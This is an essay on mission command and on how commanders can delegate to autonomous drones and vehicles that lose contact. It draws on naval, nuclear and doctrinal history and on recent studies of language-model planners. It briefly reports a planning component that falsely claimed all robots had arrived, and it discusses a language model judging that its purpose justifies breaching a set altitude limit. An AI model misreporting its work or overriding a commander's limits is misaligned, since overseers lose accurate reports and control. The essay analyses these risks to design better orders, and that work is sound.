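In *The Rules of the Game* (1996), the historian Andrew Gordon blames a command culture that had grown up around signalling. Admiral George Tryon had tried to change it a generation earlier by training captains to follow their leader's movements with hardly any signals. In 1893 Tryon ordered two columns of ships to turn towards each other when they were too close together. His second-in-command, Albert Markham, saw the danger and hesitated, but obeyed when Tryon signalled to ask what he was waiting for. Their ships collided and Tryon's sank, drowning him and 357 others. The navy then abandoned his reform, although obedience to a signal had caused the sinking.

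Evan-Thomas deserves some defence. His squadron had joined Beatty's force only days before the battle, and Beatty had not met him to explain how he liked to fight. When Beatty's orders failed to arrive, Evan-Thomas therefore lacked the shared understanding that would have let him act without them. An officer who had been told "stay with me whatever happens" would have needed no flag signal to follow Beatty. Nobody can know whether four battleships arriving sooner would have saved Indefatigable.

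### Authority that passes down when contact fails

Air forces have been slower than armies to give up central control, because a few aircraft can affect a whole region and several commanders usually want them at once. For over 45 years the US Air Force followed the principle of "centralized control, decentralized execution". In 2021 it changed this to centralised command, distributed control and decentralised execution. Coleman (2023), in *Distributed Control*, calls the revision quiet but radical.

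The US Air Force's *Command and Control* (2025) defines the three parts. Under centralised command, one air commander remains responsible for the whole effort. Under distributed control, this commander gives subordinate commanders the authority to plan, prepare, carry out and assess their own operations. Decentralised execution gives less authority. The leader of a large strike mission, for example, can adjust tasks in flight to achieve the air commander's purpose, but does not command the squadrons taking part and cannot start a different operation.

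The delegation may be permanent or conditional. *Conditions-based authorities* are powers that a commander writes into a plan and that take effect when a specified event occurs, such as a loss of contact with headquarters. The subordinate can then use them without waiting for a message. The Air Force warns that a subordinate with too little authority may exceed it, and that one with too much may produce "chaotic, uncoordinated operations".

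An author writing for the Marine Corps Association has proposed something similar for small units on isolated bases. Headquarters would forecast likely situations, including hostile acts short of war, and grant "springing" authority that takes effect if one of them arises. This only helps if somebody foresaw the situation. The US Air Force makes a related criticism of its commanders' recent habit of treating delegation as a contract of the form "if this, then you can do that". It also wants subordinates to exploit opportunities that nobody predicted. Yet a list of conditions and permitted responses is by far the easiest kind of delegation to put into software, and a commander can inspect it beforehand.

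The US Navy uses another arrangement, *command by negation*, in which a subordinate announces an intended action and carries it out unless the commander forbids it. The Navy uses it in fleets where separate officers run the defence against aircraft, submarines and ships, and where an attack may leave no time to ask permission. The US Army encourages subordinates to do much the same.

Under command by negation, a subordinate announces an intended action and treats the commander's silence as consent. This is efficient while the link works, but if the announcement never arrives, the commander unknowingly loses the chance to object, and the subordinate may be unable to tell agreement from a dead radio. Machines could handle this better than people have, because a network can return an automatic receipt for each message. A field unit could then distinguish "received, no objection" from "not received"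 and hold back certain actions in the second case.

Central approval can come too late even when communications work. In March 1994 French peacekeepers came under Bosnian Serb artillery fire near Bihac, and two NATO attack aircraft arrived within minutes of their request. The UN's special representative took several hours to approve a strike while seeking a political solution. By midnight, when the approval came, bad weather and other problems made the attack impossible. The US Air Force presents this as a clear failure to delegate authority. It looks less clear from the UN's side, because bombing a party to the negotiations could have had consequences that the pilots could not judge.

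### Professing the method and practising it

Before the 2019 manual appeared, General Stephen Townsend, then in charge of US Army doctrine, said many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to a news article from Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Senior leaders thought mandatory training had left junior officers with too little to lead. The US Air Force concedes that it praised decentralisation for decades while centralising at all levels. General Charles Q. Brown, then its chief of staff, wrote that a culture of mission command needs daily practice in simple situations and that writing it into doctrine does not create one, according to Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023).

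The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach* is harsher, putting the US Army's command culture about a hundred years behind. An article from NDU Press (2020) objects that such critics often mistake the German method for simple decentralisation, and so propose pushing every decision as far down the chain of command as possible. Sigg's evidence supports that objection, since even the German army, which supposedly did this, did not do it consistently.

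The US Air Force notes that commanders who are held responsible for failures beyond their control protect themselves by taking decisions away from their subordinates, and a good communications link makes this easy. When the link fails, the force has to rely on subordinates who have never made an important decision alone. Software would not get out of practice in this way, but a commander who closely directs an AI-controlled unit every day over a good link learns very little about what it does without one.

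### Nuclear weapons: the exception

The US Air Force says that mission command does not suit every mission, and it gives nuclear operations as an example. Initiative leads to mistakes, and nuclear forces need consistency.

The same rigidity can be disastrous elsewhere. Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers, also planned most of the B-52 raids on North Vietnam in December 1972. Its headquarters in Nebraska sent successive formations over Hanoi from the same direction and at the same altitude, and had them leave by the same routes. It forbade evasive manoeuvres on the bomb run, and it took no advice from crews who came back. The North Vietnamese shot down or damaged 24 of the bombers.

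Peter Feaver described the underlying problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992) as the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, and never to go off by accident or without authorisation. Measures that help with one goal tend to hurt the other. A lock that needs a code from the president guards against a rogue officer, but it may prevent retaliation if an enemy kills the president first. Feaver contrasts "assertive" control, which favours "never", with "delegative" control, which favours "always".

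American nuclear forces depended on contact to different degrees. Strategic Air Command's bombers could take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue. This was the opposite of command by negation, in which subordinates proceed unless told to stop. From 1962 the United States also fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe. Its missile submarines went without such locks for decades, partly because a submarine out of contact could not receive the code.

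President Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons against an attacker if there was no time to consult the president or no way to reach him. Documents published by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, show that he approved the authorisation in May 1957 and that detailed instructions were in place by 1959.

Such conditions are hard to draft well. According to notes of a White House meeting in October 1968, which the Archive published in 2012, the plan then in force called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or went missing during an attack, even a conventional one. President Lyndon Johnson approved a narrower version. Nobody had wanted the old plan carried out as written, but it was the standing instruction for people who would have had no one to ask.

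Each new British prime minister writes sealed letters by hand to the commanders of the country's four missile submarines, saying what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays locked in a safe on board, and officials destroy it unread when the prime minister leaves office. The contents are secret, but the options are said to include retaliating, not retaliating, joining an ally's forces, and using the commander's own judgement. Before opening the letter, the commander has to establish that the government has been destroyed. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

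The Soviet Union partly automated its system for ordering nuclear retaliation. As David Hoffman describes it in *The Dead Hand* (2009), the system, called Perimeter, went into service in 1985, after its designers had considered and dropped a fully automatic version. Leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and it lost contact with the high command, launch authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. One aim was to let leaders wait out an uncertain warning, because they no longer had to fire at once to be sure of retaliating.

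All of these arrangements required some evidence of war besides silence before anyone could fire, and Perimeter also required an earlier decision by the leadership. The submarine B-59 shows how such evidence can mislead. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships found it near Cuba and dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Washington had told Moscow about this signal, but the crew apparently never heard about it. They had been out of contact with Moscow, the air on board was hot and foul, and they had a nuclear torpedo.

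Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Vasily Arkhipov, a more senior officer who was travelling on B-59, helped to calm him, and the submarine surfaced. Other accounts place the most dangerous moment after it surfaced, when American aircraft flew over, firing and dropping flares. Veterans also disagree about what the captains' orders allowed. It seems well established that the crew had a nuclear weapon, no contact and a plausible reason to think they were at war, and that men on board decided to wait.

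Commanders had good reasons to treat nuclear use differently from the rest of war. Mission command assumes that the subordinate on the spot knows more than the commander, but B-59's officers knew less, because the facts that mattered most, such as whether a war had started and whether the governments were talking, were known in Moscow and Washington. In battle there is also usually a chance to correct a mistake. A bomber crew can still respond to a *recall*, an order that ends or reverses a mission already under way, but a missile in flight cannot. Delay also matters less, at least for a hidden submarine, which can retaliate tomorrow as well as today.

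These reasons apply to particular acts more than to whole classes of weapon. A drone that has lost contact and moves to a better viewpoint can move back later. If it fires on a vehicle that its controller has just learned is an ambulance, it may kill the people inside before the controller can call off the attack.

### Which principles a machine can meet

In 2020 Robert Bunker, a security analyst, assessed which of the US Army's principles of mission command an armed robot could meet. In 2026 Hepworth and his co-authors did the same for six principles that recur in Western doctrine, and were more optimistic than he was about four of them.

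| Principle | 2020 rating | 2026 rating | Main reason for the 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No | A machine cannot trust its commander |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, as "functional confidence" | It can hold a working model of mission and limits |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes | Intent supplies goals and bounds for its planning |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes | Orders can state results without methods |
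| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within bounds | It can solve local problems nobody foresaw |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes | It can calculate and compare risks |

The new ratings rely on a fictional story in which an uncrewed vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes, and the commander picks a partly covered one and ranks concealment above speed. The commander also tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle confirms its orders in a backbrief. It later slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey time, and tells the commander.

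Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. Partway along, contact returns and the commander approves.

A human driver who did this would be following US Army doctrine closely, since the matter was urgent, the commander was out of reach and the detour served the purpose. But the story is invented, so it isn't evidence that a real machine would choose as well. The vehicle correctly judged that the 5% limit was flexible and that concealment mattered more. With slightly worse judgement, it might have decided that saving the soldier's life justified the fast route across open ground, and drawn fire onto the rest of the unit. Whoever writes the order has to work out how to mark which limits are flexible.

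The rating for shared understanding is the weakest. Hepworth and colleagues point out that researchers measure such understanding only from the human side, and that nobody has properly defined what it would mean for the machine. A backbrief helps, but a machine's fluent summary of an order is limited evidence that it will apply the order well in conditions the summary did not cover.

The answer for mission orders and intent is a more cautious yes. Machines can already turn a stated result into a plan, as Scout AI's truck demonstration showed, but intent also includes the purpose behind that result. The drone in the demonstration was told to destroy a truck but, as far as anyone has reported, not why. Disciplined initiative depends on knowing the purpose, so its rating can be no better than the rating for intent.

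According to both assessments, a machine can accept risk. It can compare probabilities if its estimates are sound, but in the story the wounded soldier bore the risk and the commander answered for it. The US Army holds that commanders can delegate authority but never responsibility. On that view, the machine only manages a risk that a person has accepted.

### What could replace training, trust, punishment and conscience

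Mission command works among people partly because years of shared training let them understand much more than a short order states. For machines, the nearest substitutes are simulation, testing and certification, along with exercises in which commanders learn how a particular system behaves. In Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), the commander prepares an "advance control directive" that sets out what an autonomous system may do across a range of situations. It is modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak. Devitt suggests that the higher commander should understand the directive for every system and accept ultimate responsibility for deploying the system. That seems workable for a dozen systems but doubtful for several hundred.

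Junior officers take more initiative when they trust their commander to back them. A machine does not need this trust, because its readiness to act depends on its design. The commander still needs to trust the machine, however, and its record is a weaker basis for trust than an officer's. A lieutenant who does well in exercises gives some evidence of good character, which should carry over to new situations, whereas a machine's good record is evidence mainly about situations like those in its tests.

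Soldiers can also misread a machine's familiar behaviour. Hepworth and his co-authors imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant. It does so because a quirk in its reward function, the scoring rule used in training, makes it favour familiar data when it chooses a beacon to follow, but the soldiers would naturally take this for loyalty. While the sergeant stays with the platoon, either cause would produce the same behaviour.

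Fear of punishment influences people even when nobody is watching, because they expect to account for their actions when they return. It can also make them too timid, so the US Army's 1941 field manual said that inaction would be censured more harshly than an honest error of judgement. Penalties in a machine's training can strike a similar balance between acting wrongly and failing to act, but engineers apply them before the mission. If the resulting balance is wrong, the prospect of an inquiry will not restrain a machine that was never trained to take one into account. Engineers can withdraw or retrain the machine afterwards, and investigators can hold its makers and commanders to account, which gives those people reasons to be careful beforehand.

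Conscience is the hardest human quality to replace. Bunker wrote that machines have no morals or emotions and do not understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", according to a summary from AUSA, the Association of the United States Army. Designers can build in legal and ethical limits, and software can refuse orders that break them, but these limits cover only the cases someone thought of. People have sometimes stopped short of a terrible act that their orders arguably allowed, and an army may rely on that restraint without having written it down.

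Nuclear planners avoided relying on conscience where they could. They divided decisions between people and put locks on weapons so that a crew without the code could not use them, whatever it believed about the war. Designers can apply the same idea to a field unit by making it physically unable to take certain actions without a fresh message from outside. This protects against bad judgement in the machine as well as bad orders, but it has the same drawback as it had for submarines, because a unit that cannot receive the message cannot act even when its commander would have wanted it to.

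## Writing an order a machine can follow alone

Once a field unit loses its link, any detail that its commander left out of the order stays missing until contact returns. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of missing details, though with AI agents that work on files and code, not with robots. They deleted parts of the instructions for tasks that the agents could complete. On one set of tasks, which tested the use of software tools, five models had solved 87 to 100% with full instructions, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked. They solved about 45 to 61% with one piece deleted and about 36 to 44% with two deleted. Agents that could question a simulated user recovered part of the loss, but a field unit can't question its commander without a link.

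The drop is partly due to how the researchers chose their sample, since half of the incomplete tasks were ones that agents had always failed in earlier trials. Their finding about wording may be more useful to people who write orders. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, whereas an agent might notice if information was missing entirely.

The timing of missing information also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same tasks but supplied the deleted information partway through. Agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way in succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal no longer helped. On a set of coding tasks, however, supplying a missing rule near the end still raised success from 56% to 68%. The samples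 were small, but if field units behave similarly, a few seconds of contact late in a mission would be enough to add a prohibition, but it would be too late to explain the mission's purpose, so the purpose has to be in the order at launch.

### Preloading the key tasks

In *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, US Army intelligence officer Matthew Corbett proposes loading a version of the commander's intent into a drone before takeoff. He concentrates on "key tasks", the main things a force must do to reach its end state, because they are the easiest part of the intent to turn into instructions for a machine.

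His example is a ground unit that has to find certain enemy equipment. Its staff rank the equipment by importance and list the areas where it is likely to be. Soon after launch, jamming cuts the drones off from their operators, and each drone switches to its preloaded tasks. It visits the listed areas in order while recognition software checks the camera images for the ranked equipment. If the enemy is also jamming satellite positioning, the drone estimates its position from its own movement and surroundings. When it finds a piece of the equipment, it flies back towards the place where it lost the link, then on towards its operator, until contact returns. It then reports the location, and the operator assigns the same tasks again or new ones.

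This is a clear improvement on an ordinary return-to-base rule, because the drone flies back to deliver what it has found.

The example also shows the limits of a task list. Corbett does not say whether the drone should turn back after its first find or search the remaining areas first. If the equipment moves every hour, the staff need the first sighting quickly. If they want a full count by the next morning, the drone should finish the list. The answer depends on the purpose, the part of the intent that is hardest to translate.

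He argues that specific, closed tasks help keep people involved in decisions about force, because the drone in his example only looks and reports. But he acknowledges that its report would probably lead another unit to attack, so a recognition error could still kill someone. If the drone had to bring back its pictures as well as a location, a person could at least check the pictures.

### Recording decisions in advance

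The advance control directive in Devitt's *Meaningful human command*, which records a commander's decisions before the link fails, is much more detailed. Its suggested contents include the machine's weaknesses, the conditions it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, its legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. It also covers how to recover a damaged machine and what records the machine must keep. One of the less controversial uses would be for robots that search underground tunnels for trapped miners.

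While out of contact, the machine would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive and choose among the responses it allows. When contact returned, the machine would send a record of its actions. Commanders would prepare by working through simulations with lawyers and engineers. The simulations would slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that a person could judge each decision.

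Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that the medical directives that inspired the idea often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely follows the course that patient and doctor discussed. Devitt replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to functions that people can plan for. This is persuasive for a robot in a mine but less so for one on a battlefield. A relative or doctor can also interpret a patient's directive at the bedside, while a machine in the field has to interpret its own.

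The directive does cover a decision that a list of tasks easily leaves out. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help civilians on a stranded boat nearby. If a planner listed only tasks, the vessel would sail past the boat, even though the planner had never considered whether it should help.

The two proposals could be combined. A directive this long suits a particular type of machine and mission, and a commander could then write a much shorter order for each flight.

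### An order for an unarmed drone

Suppose a commander wants a camera drone to scout for a relief convoy and expects hills to block the link. In ordinary words, the order might be:

> A convoy carrying water and medicine leaves at 14:00 and has to cross the river. Find it a bridge that its lorries can use. Look at North Bridge first, then Mill Bridge, then South Bridge, and photograph the deck and both ends of each. Stay in the valley, keep above 60 metres and don't land on the way. Be back in contact by 13:30, and tell us what you couldn't check. If the convoy has already crossed, come home.

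Software needs the same order as separate fields, some of which force the commander to add details:

| Part of the order | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Let the convoy's commander choose a bridge that loaded lorries can use |
| End state | By 13:30 the commander has clear pictures of all three bridges, or knows which ones are missing |
| Ranked tasks | Photograph the deck and both ends of (1) North Bridge, (2) Mill Bridge, (3) South Bridge |
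| Prohibited acts | Flying below 60 metres on the mission; landing away from base |
| Area and time | The valley between the dam and the railway, from 12:30 to 13:30 |
| Assumptions | The convoy has not crossed yet; the bridges are where the stored map shows them |
| Stopping conditions | All tasks finished, battery down to 40%, or position uncertain by more than 100 metres |
| Later report | Each bridge as photographed, failed or skipped, with times; any departure from the order, with the reason |

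The purpose lets the drone judge situations the tasks don't cover. Without it, the drone could complete every task and bring back nothing the convoy can use. The end state defines success, so three pictures that show only fog don't count as a finished mission. The ranking determines what to give up when the battery runs low. Without it, the software would apply some rule that isn't in the order, such as visiting the nearest bridge first.

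Prohibitions rule out methods that would otherwise serve the purpose. For example, flying just above the rooftops is a sensible way to get a sharper picture unless the order forbids it. Limits on area and time contain the damage if the rest of the order is wrong, and they narrow the search for a drone that fails to return. Like any geofence, the area limit fails if the drone's position estimate is wrong, so the order also ends the mission when that estimate becomes too uncertain.

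The assumptions are the facts that made the order worth giving. If the drone sees the lorries on the far bank, it can drop the mission. Without this entry, it would keep following a *stale order*, one where the facts or wishes behind it have changed. But it can only test assumptions that its sensors can observe, and a camera cannot show that headquarters has cancelled the convoy. Stopping conditions cover the drone's own state and progress. Without them, it might search until its battery ran out.

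The later report can mislead if it is careless. Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control*, studied software that turns commands in everyday language into plans for 20 simulated robots. In one run, a component reported "All agents arrived" although one of the requested robots had never moved. The software had replanned partway through, dropped that robot, and then checked only the robots that remained. The researchers recommend listing separately which robots the operator requested, which the plan included, which it skipped and which arrived. The bridge order applies the same rule to bridges, so the drone can't leave one out and still report complete success.

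### A landslide and a low cloud

The drone loses contact at 12:40 and reaches North Bridge, which is intact. It photographs the deck and both ends and marks the task as finished. On the way to the next bridge, its camera passes over the road the convoy would have to take, which a landslide has buried two kilometres short of North Bridge.

The order does not tell the drone to report the landslide. If the drone follows the wording exactly, the commander receives three good pictures and sends the lorries to a dead end. The order's purpose clearly requires reporting the landslide, and almost any commander would want the drone to do so, since it breaks no limit and takes a few seconds.

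At Mill Bridge the drone meets low cloud. It can't see anything from 60 metres but could probably see the deck from 40. According to the tasks and prohibitions, it should record a failure and move on, but going lower seems to serve the purpose better.

The right answer here depends on why the commander chose 60 metres, which the drone can't tell from the number alone. If the limit was there to protect a cheap drone from treetops, a commander with thirsty people waiting would gladly risk the drone. But the limit may be there because displaced families are camping beside the bridge and armed drones have attacked them before, so a low pass could cause a panic.

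A better order would mark each limit as firm or adjustable and give the reason for it. This marking would also have helped the casualty vehicle in Hepworth and colleagues' *Meaningful Human Command*, which had to infer that it could exceed its limit on delay. If the commander hasn't marked a limit, treating it as firm is the safer default. The drone would then go on to South Bridge and report that it could not see Mill Bridge.

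The commander can easily fix the landslide problem too, by adding an instruction to report anything that would stop a lorry on the way to a bridge. But each correction only covers a case that somebody has now thought of. The next surprise might be a sign at South Bridge giving a weight limit of five tonnes, which is not quite an obstacle on the way.

### Why no order can be complete

Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts. A complete contract would settle what each party must do in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why nobody writes one. People can't foresee every situation, and it takes time to think through and draft terms for the ones they can. Some conditions are too hard to describe precisely or to verify afterwards. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know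 more later. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 omits what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the goals people give AI systems are routinely, and largely unavoidably, incomplete for much the same reasons. The bridge order has both kinds of gap. The commander did not foresee the landslide, and no photograph can fully verify the condition "a bridge that loaded lorries can use".

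Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. In an example the two researchers borrow from earlier work on AI safety, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its goal covers only boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase, because the contract has an unwritten term against breaking things and the worker expects some penalty for doing so.

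Adding "don't break vases" to the robot's instructions would not be enough. If the boxes contained medical equipment that injured people urgently needed, nobody would care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think loading a community's particular norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can consult outside norms and work out what those norms imply, as people do.

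This is harder for a field unit without a communications link. Parties to a contract can renegotiate when something unexpected happens, and a court can settle what the contract meant. The unit cannot renegotiate, and any inquiry comes after it has acted. It has to rely on its own model of what its commander and the surrounding society would accept, and nobody can correct that model during the mission.

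Precise targets can make the problem worse. Economists have found that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest, as when teachers paid by test results neglect what the tests don't cover. An order that scored the drone on the number of bridges photographed would favour three quick, useless pictures over one careful one. Leaving such a score out may sometimes be better, even though it is the easiest thing to specify.

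### Fixed lists and interpreted intent

A commander can deal with an incomplete order in two ways. The first is to accept the gaps and give the machine a fixed list of instructions. In the bridge mission, the drone can photograph each of the three bridges, fail to photograph it, or skip it. That makes 27 combinations, and engineers can test them all. The drone would not report the landslide or fly below 60 metres, and everyone would know these limits in advance.

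The other way is to give an onboard language model the purpose and let it interpret what that requires. The model might well report the landslide, but it might also decide that the purpose justified flying lower at Mill Bridge. Engineers cannot list every situation in which it might reason like that.

Recent tests give some idea of how often such models go wrong. *VerifyLLM* (2025) examined plans for 71 instructions from five very small models, with at most 3 billion parameters each, fewer than the vehicle models in Scout AI's demonstration. The plans left out 10 or 11 necessary actions on average, including safety checks. Larger models do better. In Tuzov and colleagues' test of 44 commands, five models small enough to run on a local computer produced acceptable plans 70 to 87% of the time. The best of the larger models got 93%, but these ran on remote servers, which a machine couldn't reach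 without a link.

A plan counted as "acceptable" if it had the right format and met a few requirements of the command. In simulation, one correctly formatted plan lined the robots up side by side when the operator had asked for a column. A stricter format did not reliably help. When the researchers made the models fill in a fixed template, one local model improved from 70 to 78%, but another fell from 87 to 19%.

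*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) presents a much stronger check for farm robots. One language model turns a farmer's request into a plan. A second, working separately, turns the same request into a formula in temporal logic, a mathematical language for describing the order of events. A third model, from a different company, judges whether sample missions that fit the formula match the request. A program called a model checker then searches every possible run of the plan for one that breaks the formula. If it finds one, the first model tries again.

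In simulation, this system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts at missions with exact wording. With looser wording, such as "low" instead of "less than 30°C", it succeeded in 19 of 25. It also succeeded in all 20 attempts at missions that came from farmers.

One of the farmers asked for a 300-foot row of seeds. The field measured only about 285 by 275 feet, so the robot would have driven out of it, possibly into danger. The models had the field's dimensions, but the plan still passed, apparently in all five attempts. The checker confirmed that the plan matched the request, but the request was wrong. The version of temporal logic they used has no word for "always", though it can express "stay in the field until the planting is finished". Nobody had added that condition. Zuzuárregui and Carpin now call for constraints that apply to every mission.

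A sensible compromise is to do most of the interpreting before launch, while people can still answer questions. *OrbitTAMP* (2026), a planning system for spacecraft that approach one another, uses a language model to turn an operator's command into a structured specification. The model fills in only what the command supports and leaves the rest blank, and later planning stages may not change its entries. A commander could look at the blanks and decide which ones matter. The system's developers tested it on commands they generated from templates, which made scoring easy because they knew the right answer to each, but real commanders give less orderly commands.

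During the mission, simple software can enforce the firm limits while the language model interprets the purpose within them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) goes further, proposing that a legal officer review each mission plan and that the machine's own hardware then enforce the plan's clauses. Its example is an imaginary search-and-rescue drone. Such hardware could keep the bridge drone above 60 metres regardless of its language model's output, but it could not check whether 60 metres was a sensible limit.

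### Giving machines tasks that people can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests choosing tasks by how well someone can check the result. Under its rule of "contract-first decomposition", whoever delegates a task keeps splitting it until the available methods can verify each part's outcome. In the bridge mission, a person can easily check whether a photograph shows the whole deck, but nobody could easily check a drone's verdict that the bridge will bear a ten-tonne lorry. The order therefore tells the drone to take the photographs and leaves the verdict to an engineer.

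But a machine can pass the check on every task and still fail to achieve the order's purpose. The pictures of North Bridge would have passed inspection, and the landslide would still have stopped the convoy. For some purposes, such as keeping a convoy safe, there may be no set of checkable tasks that guarantees success. The order therefore needs to state the purpose even when every task is easy to verify.

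Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable AI system may overestimate the system it delegates to and give it a task that is too hard. This could easily happen when a large central model writes orders for much smaller ones. A backbrief would help if it came from the small model that will fly the mission. Before launch, the commander could ask that model what it would do about a blocked road or a bridge hidden by cloud, and rewrite the order if the answers were bad.

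Their framework relies on supervision during the task. If something goes wrong with an irreversible act, they want the system to stop at once or refer the matter to a person. A field unit out of contact can only stop, and people can check its work only before it leaves and after it returns. Checking photographs after the mission is soon enough, because a bad picture does no harm until somebody relies on it. For an irreversible act that is too late, so the commander has to decide before launch whether the unit may do it.

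## How much discretion is worth giving

A field unit that has lost its link can follow its last order or its own judgement. The order came from a controller that could see the whole operation, but it grows steadily more out of date. The unit's judgement draws on fresh sensor readings, but it may be poor or consistently biased. A simple calculation shows roughly how long the order stays the better guide.

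### When an old order becomes the worse guide

Suppose a controller sends an uncrewed rescue boat to the last known position of a life raft, and the link then fails. Currents push the raft at random, so the expected squared distance between the raft and the position in the order grows by *v* each hour. If *v* is 4 square kilometres an hour, the raft is typically 2 kilometres from that position after one hour and 4 kilometres after four.

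The boat could instead work out where the raft has gone from its own readings of wind and current. Suppose its estimate has a bias, *b*, that always puts the raft 3 kilometres too far downwind, and random sensing errors with a variance, *s*, of 3 square kilometres. The expected squared error is then *b*² + *s*, or 9 + 3 = 12. For simplicity, assume this stays the same however long the link is down. The boat does better on its own judgement once *vt* exceeds *b*² + *s*, which means once

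*t* > (*b*² + *s*) / *v*

This gives 12/4 = 3 hours. With a bias of 6 kilometres, it gives 39/4 = 9.75 hours.

The numbers are invented, but the formula shows why bias matters so much. Doubling the bias more than triples how long the boat should stick to its order. For the boat with the larger bias, perfect sensors would cut the wait only from 9.75 hours to 9, while removing the bias would cut it to 45 minutes. The formula also treats a unit that consistently misjudges the situation the same as one that sees it correctly but pursues a slightly different goal.

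It is reasonable to assume that the order's error grows steadily for something that drifts at random. As Sun, Polyanskiy and Uysal-Biyikoglu (2017) explain in *Sampling of the Wiener Process for Remote Estimation over a Channel*, the best estimate of such a quantity is its last known value, and the expected squared error grows in proportion to that value's age.

Many conditions, such as wind and traffic, tend to return to an average instead. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) shows that the loss from relying on an old picture then rises quickly at first but levels off. If the loss initially grew at the same 4 an hour but levelled off at 30, the boat with the smaller bias would do just as well using its own judgement after about 3.8 hours. The boat with the larger bias never would, because the loss from its own judgement is 39.

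Old central information also stays useful for longer when machines' tasks depend on one another. Moeller and Krishnamachari model machines that share a resource and incur a penalty if their combined use strays from the best level. They measure delay in "coherence times", one of which is the time it takes for the correlation between an old reading and the present to fall to about 37%. For ten machines, if the shared penalty has the same weight as each machine's individual penalty, fresh local information becomes the better guide after about 0.3 coherence times. If the shared penalty weighs ten times as much, this happens after about 1.15. A drone scouting alone should therefore switch to its own judgement sooner than one flying in a timed formation, much as the US Army controls a helicopter landing more closely than the fight that follows.

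A real unit can also combine the two sources by adjusting its last order to fit what it sees. If it weighs them well, it should do at least as well as it would with either one alone. The calculation is therefore most useful for deciding which source should count for more, and when.

### Why a limit can beat both extremes

Commanders usually let subordinates choose within limits instead of giving them a fixed order or complete freedom. Economists have worked out when this is best. In their terms, a *principal* delegates a decision to an *agent*, who knows more about the situation but wants something slightly different.

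Waller (2026), a supply-chain professor at the University of Arkansas, applies this theory to military supply in *Autonomy Without Alignment Is Fragility*. Waller imagines an autonomous convoy taking ammunition to a distant unit. The routing software puts the vehicles' survival first, so it picks a safer but longer route. The unit runs low before the convoy arrives and automatically sends a second request, which takes capacity from another mission. The software worked as designed, but it gave the vehicles' survival more weight, relative to speed, than the commander did.

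To see what a limit could do here, suppose the right amount of time to spend avoiding danger is equally likely to be anything from zero to one hour. The convoy can see the danger, but the controller can't. The convoy always spends 0.2 hours (12 minutes) longer than it should, and the loss is the square of the error.

With a fixed order, the best detour is half an hour, the middle of the range, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. With full discretion, the convoy is always wrong by 0.2 hours, so the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04.

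Now the convoy may choose any detour up to a cap of 0.8 hours, or 48 minutes. If the right detour is below 0.6 hours, the cap makes no difference and the squared error is still 0.04. This happens 60% of the time, so it adds 0.024 to the average. In the other 40% of cases, the right detour is between 0.6 and 1 hour and the convoy always takes 0.8. That is sometimes too long and sometimes too short, but never by more than 0.2 hours, and the average squared error is 0.04/3, or about 0.013. These cases add about 0.005, for a total of 0.029.

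The best cap is 0.8. Whenever the convoy reaches the cap, the cap works as a fixed order, and the best fixed order is the middle of the range of cases it covers. With a cap *c* and a bias *b*, the convoy reaches the cap when the right detour is between *c* − *b* and 1. The middle of that range is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2, which equals *c* when *c* = 1 − *b*, or 0.8 for a bias of 0.2.

| Bias (hours) | Fixed order | Full discretion | Best cap | Cost with best cap |
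|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
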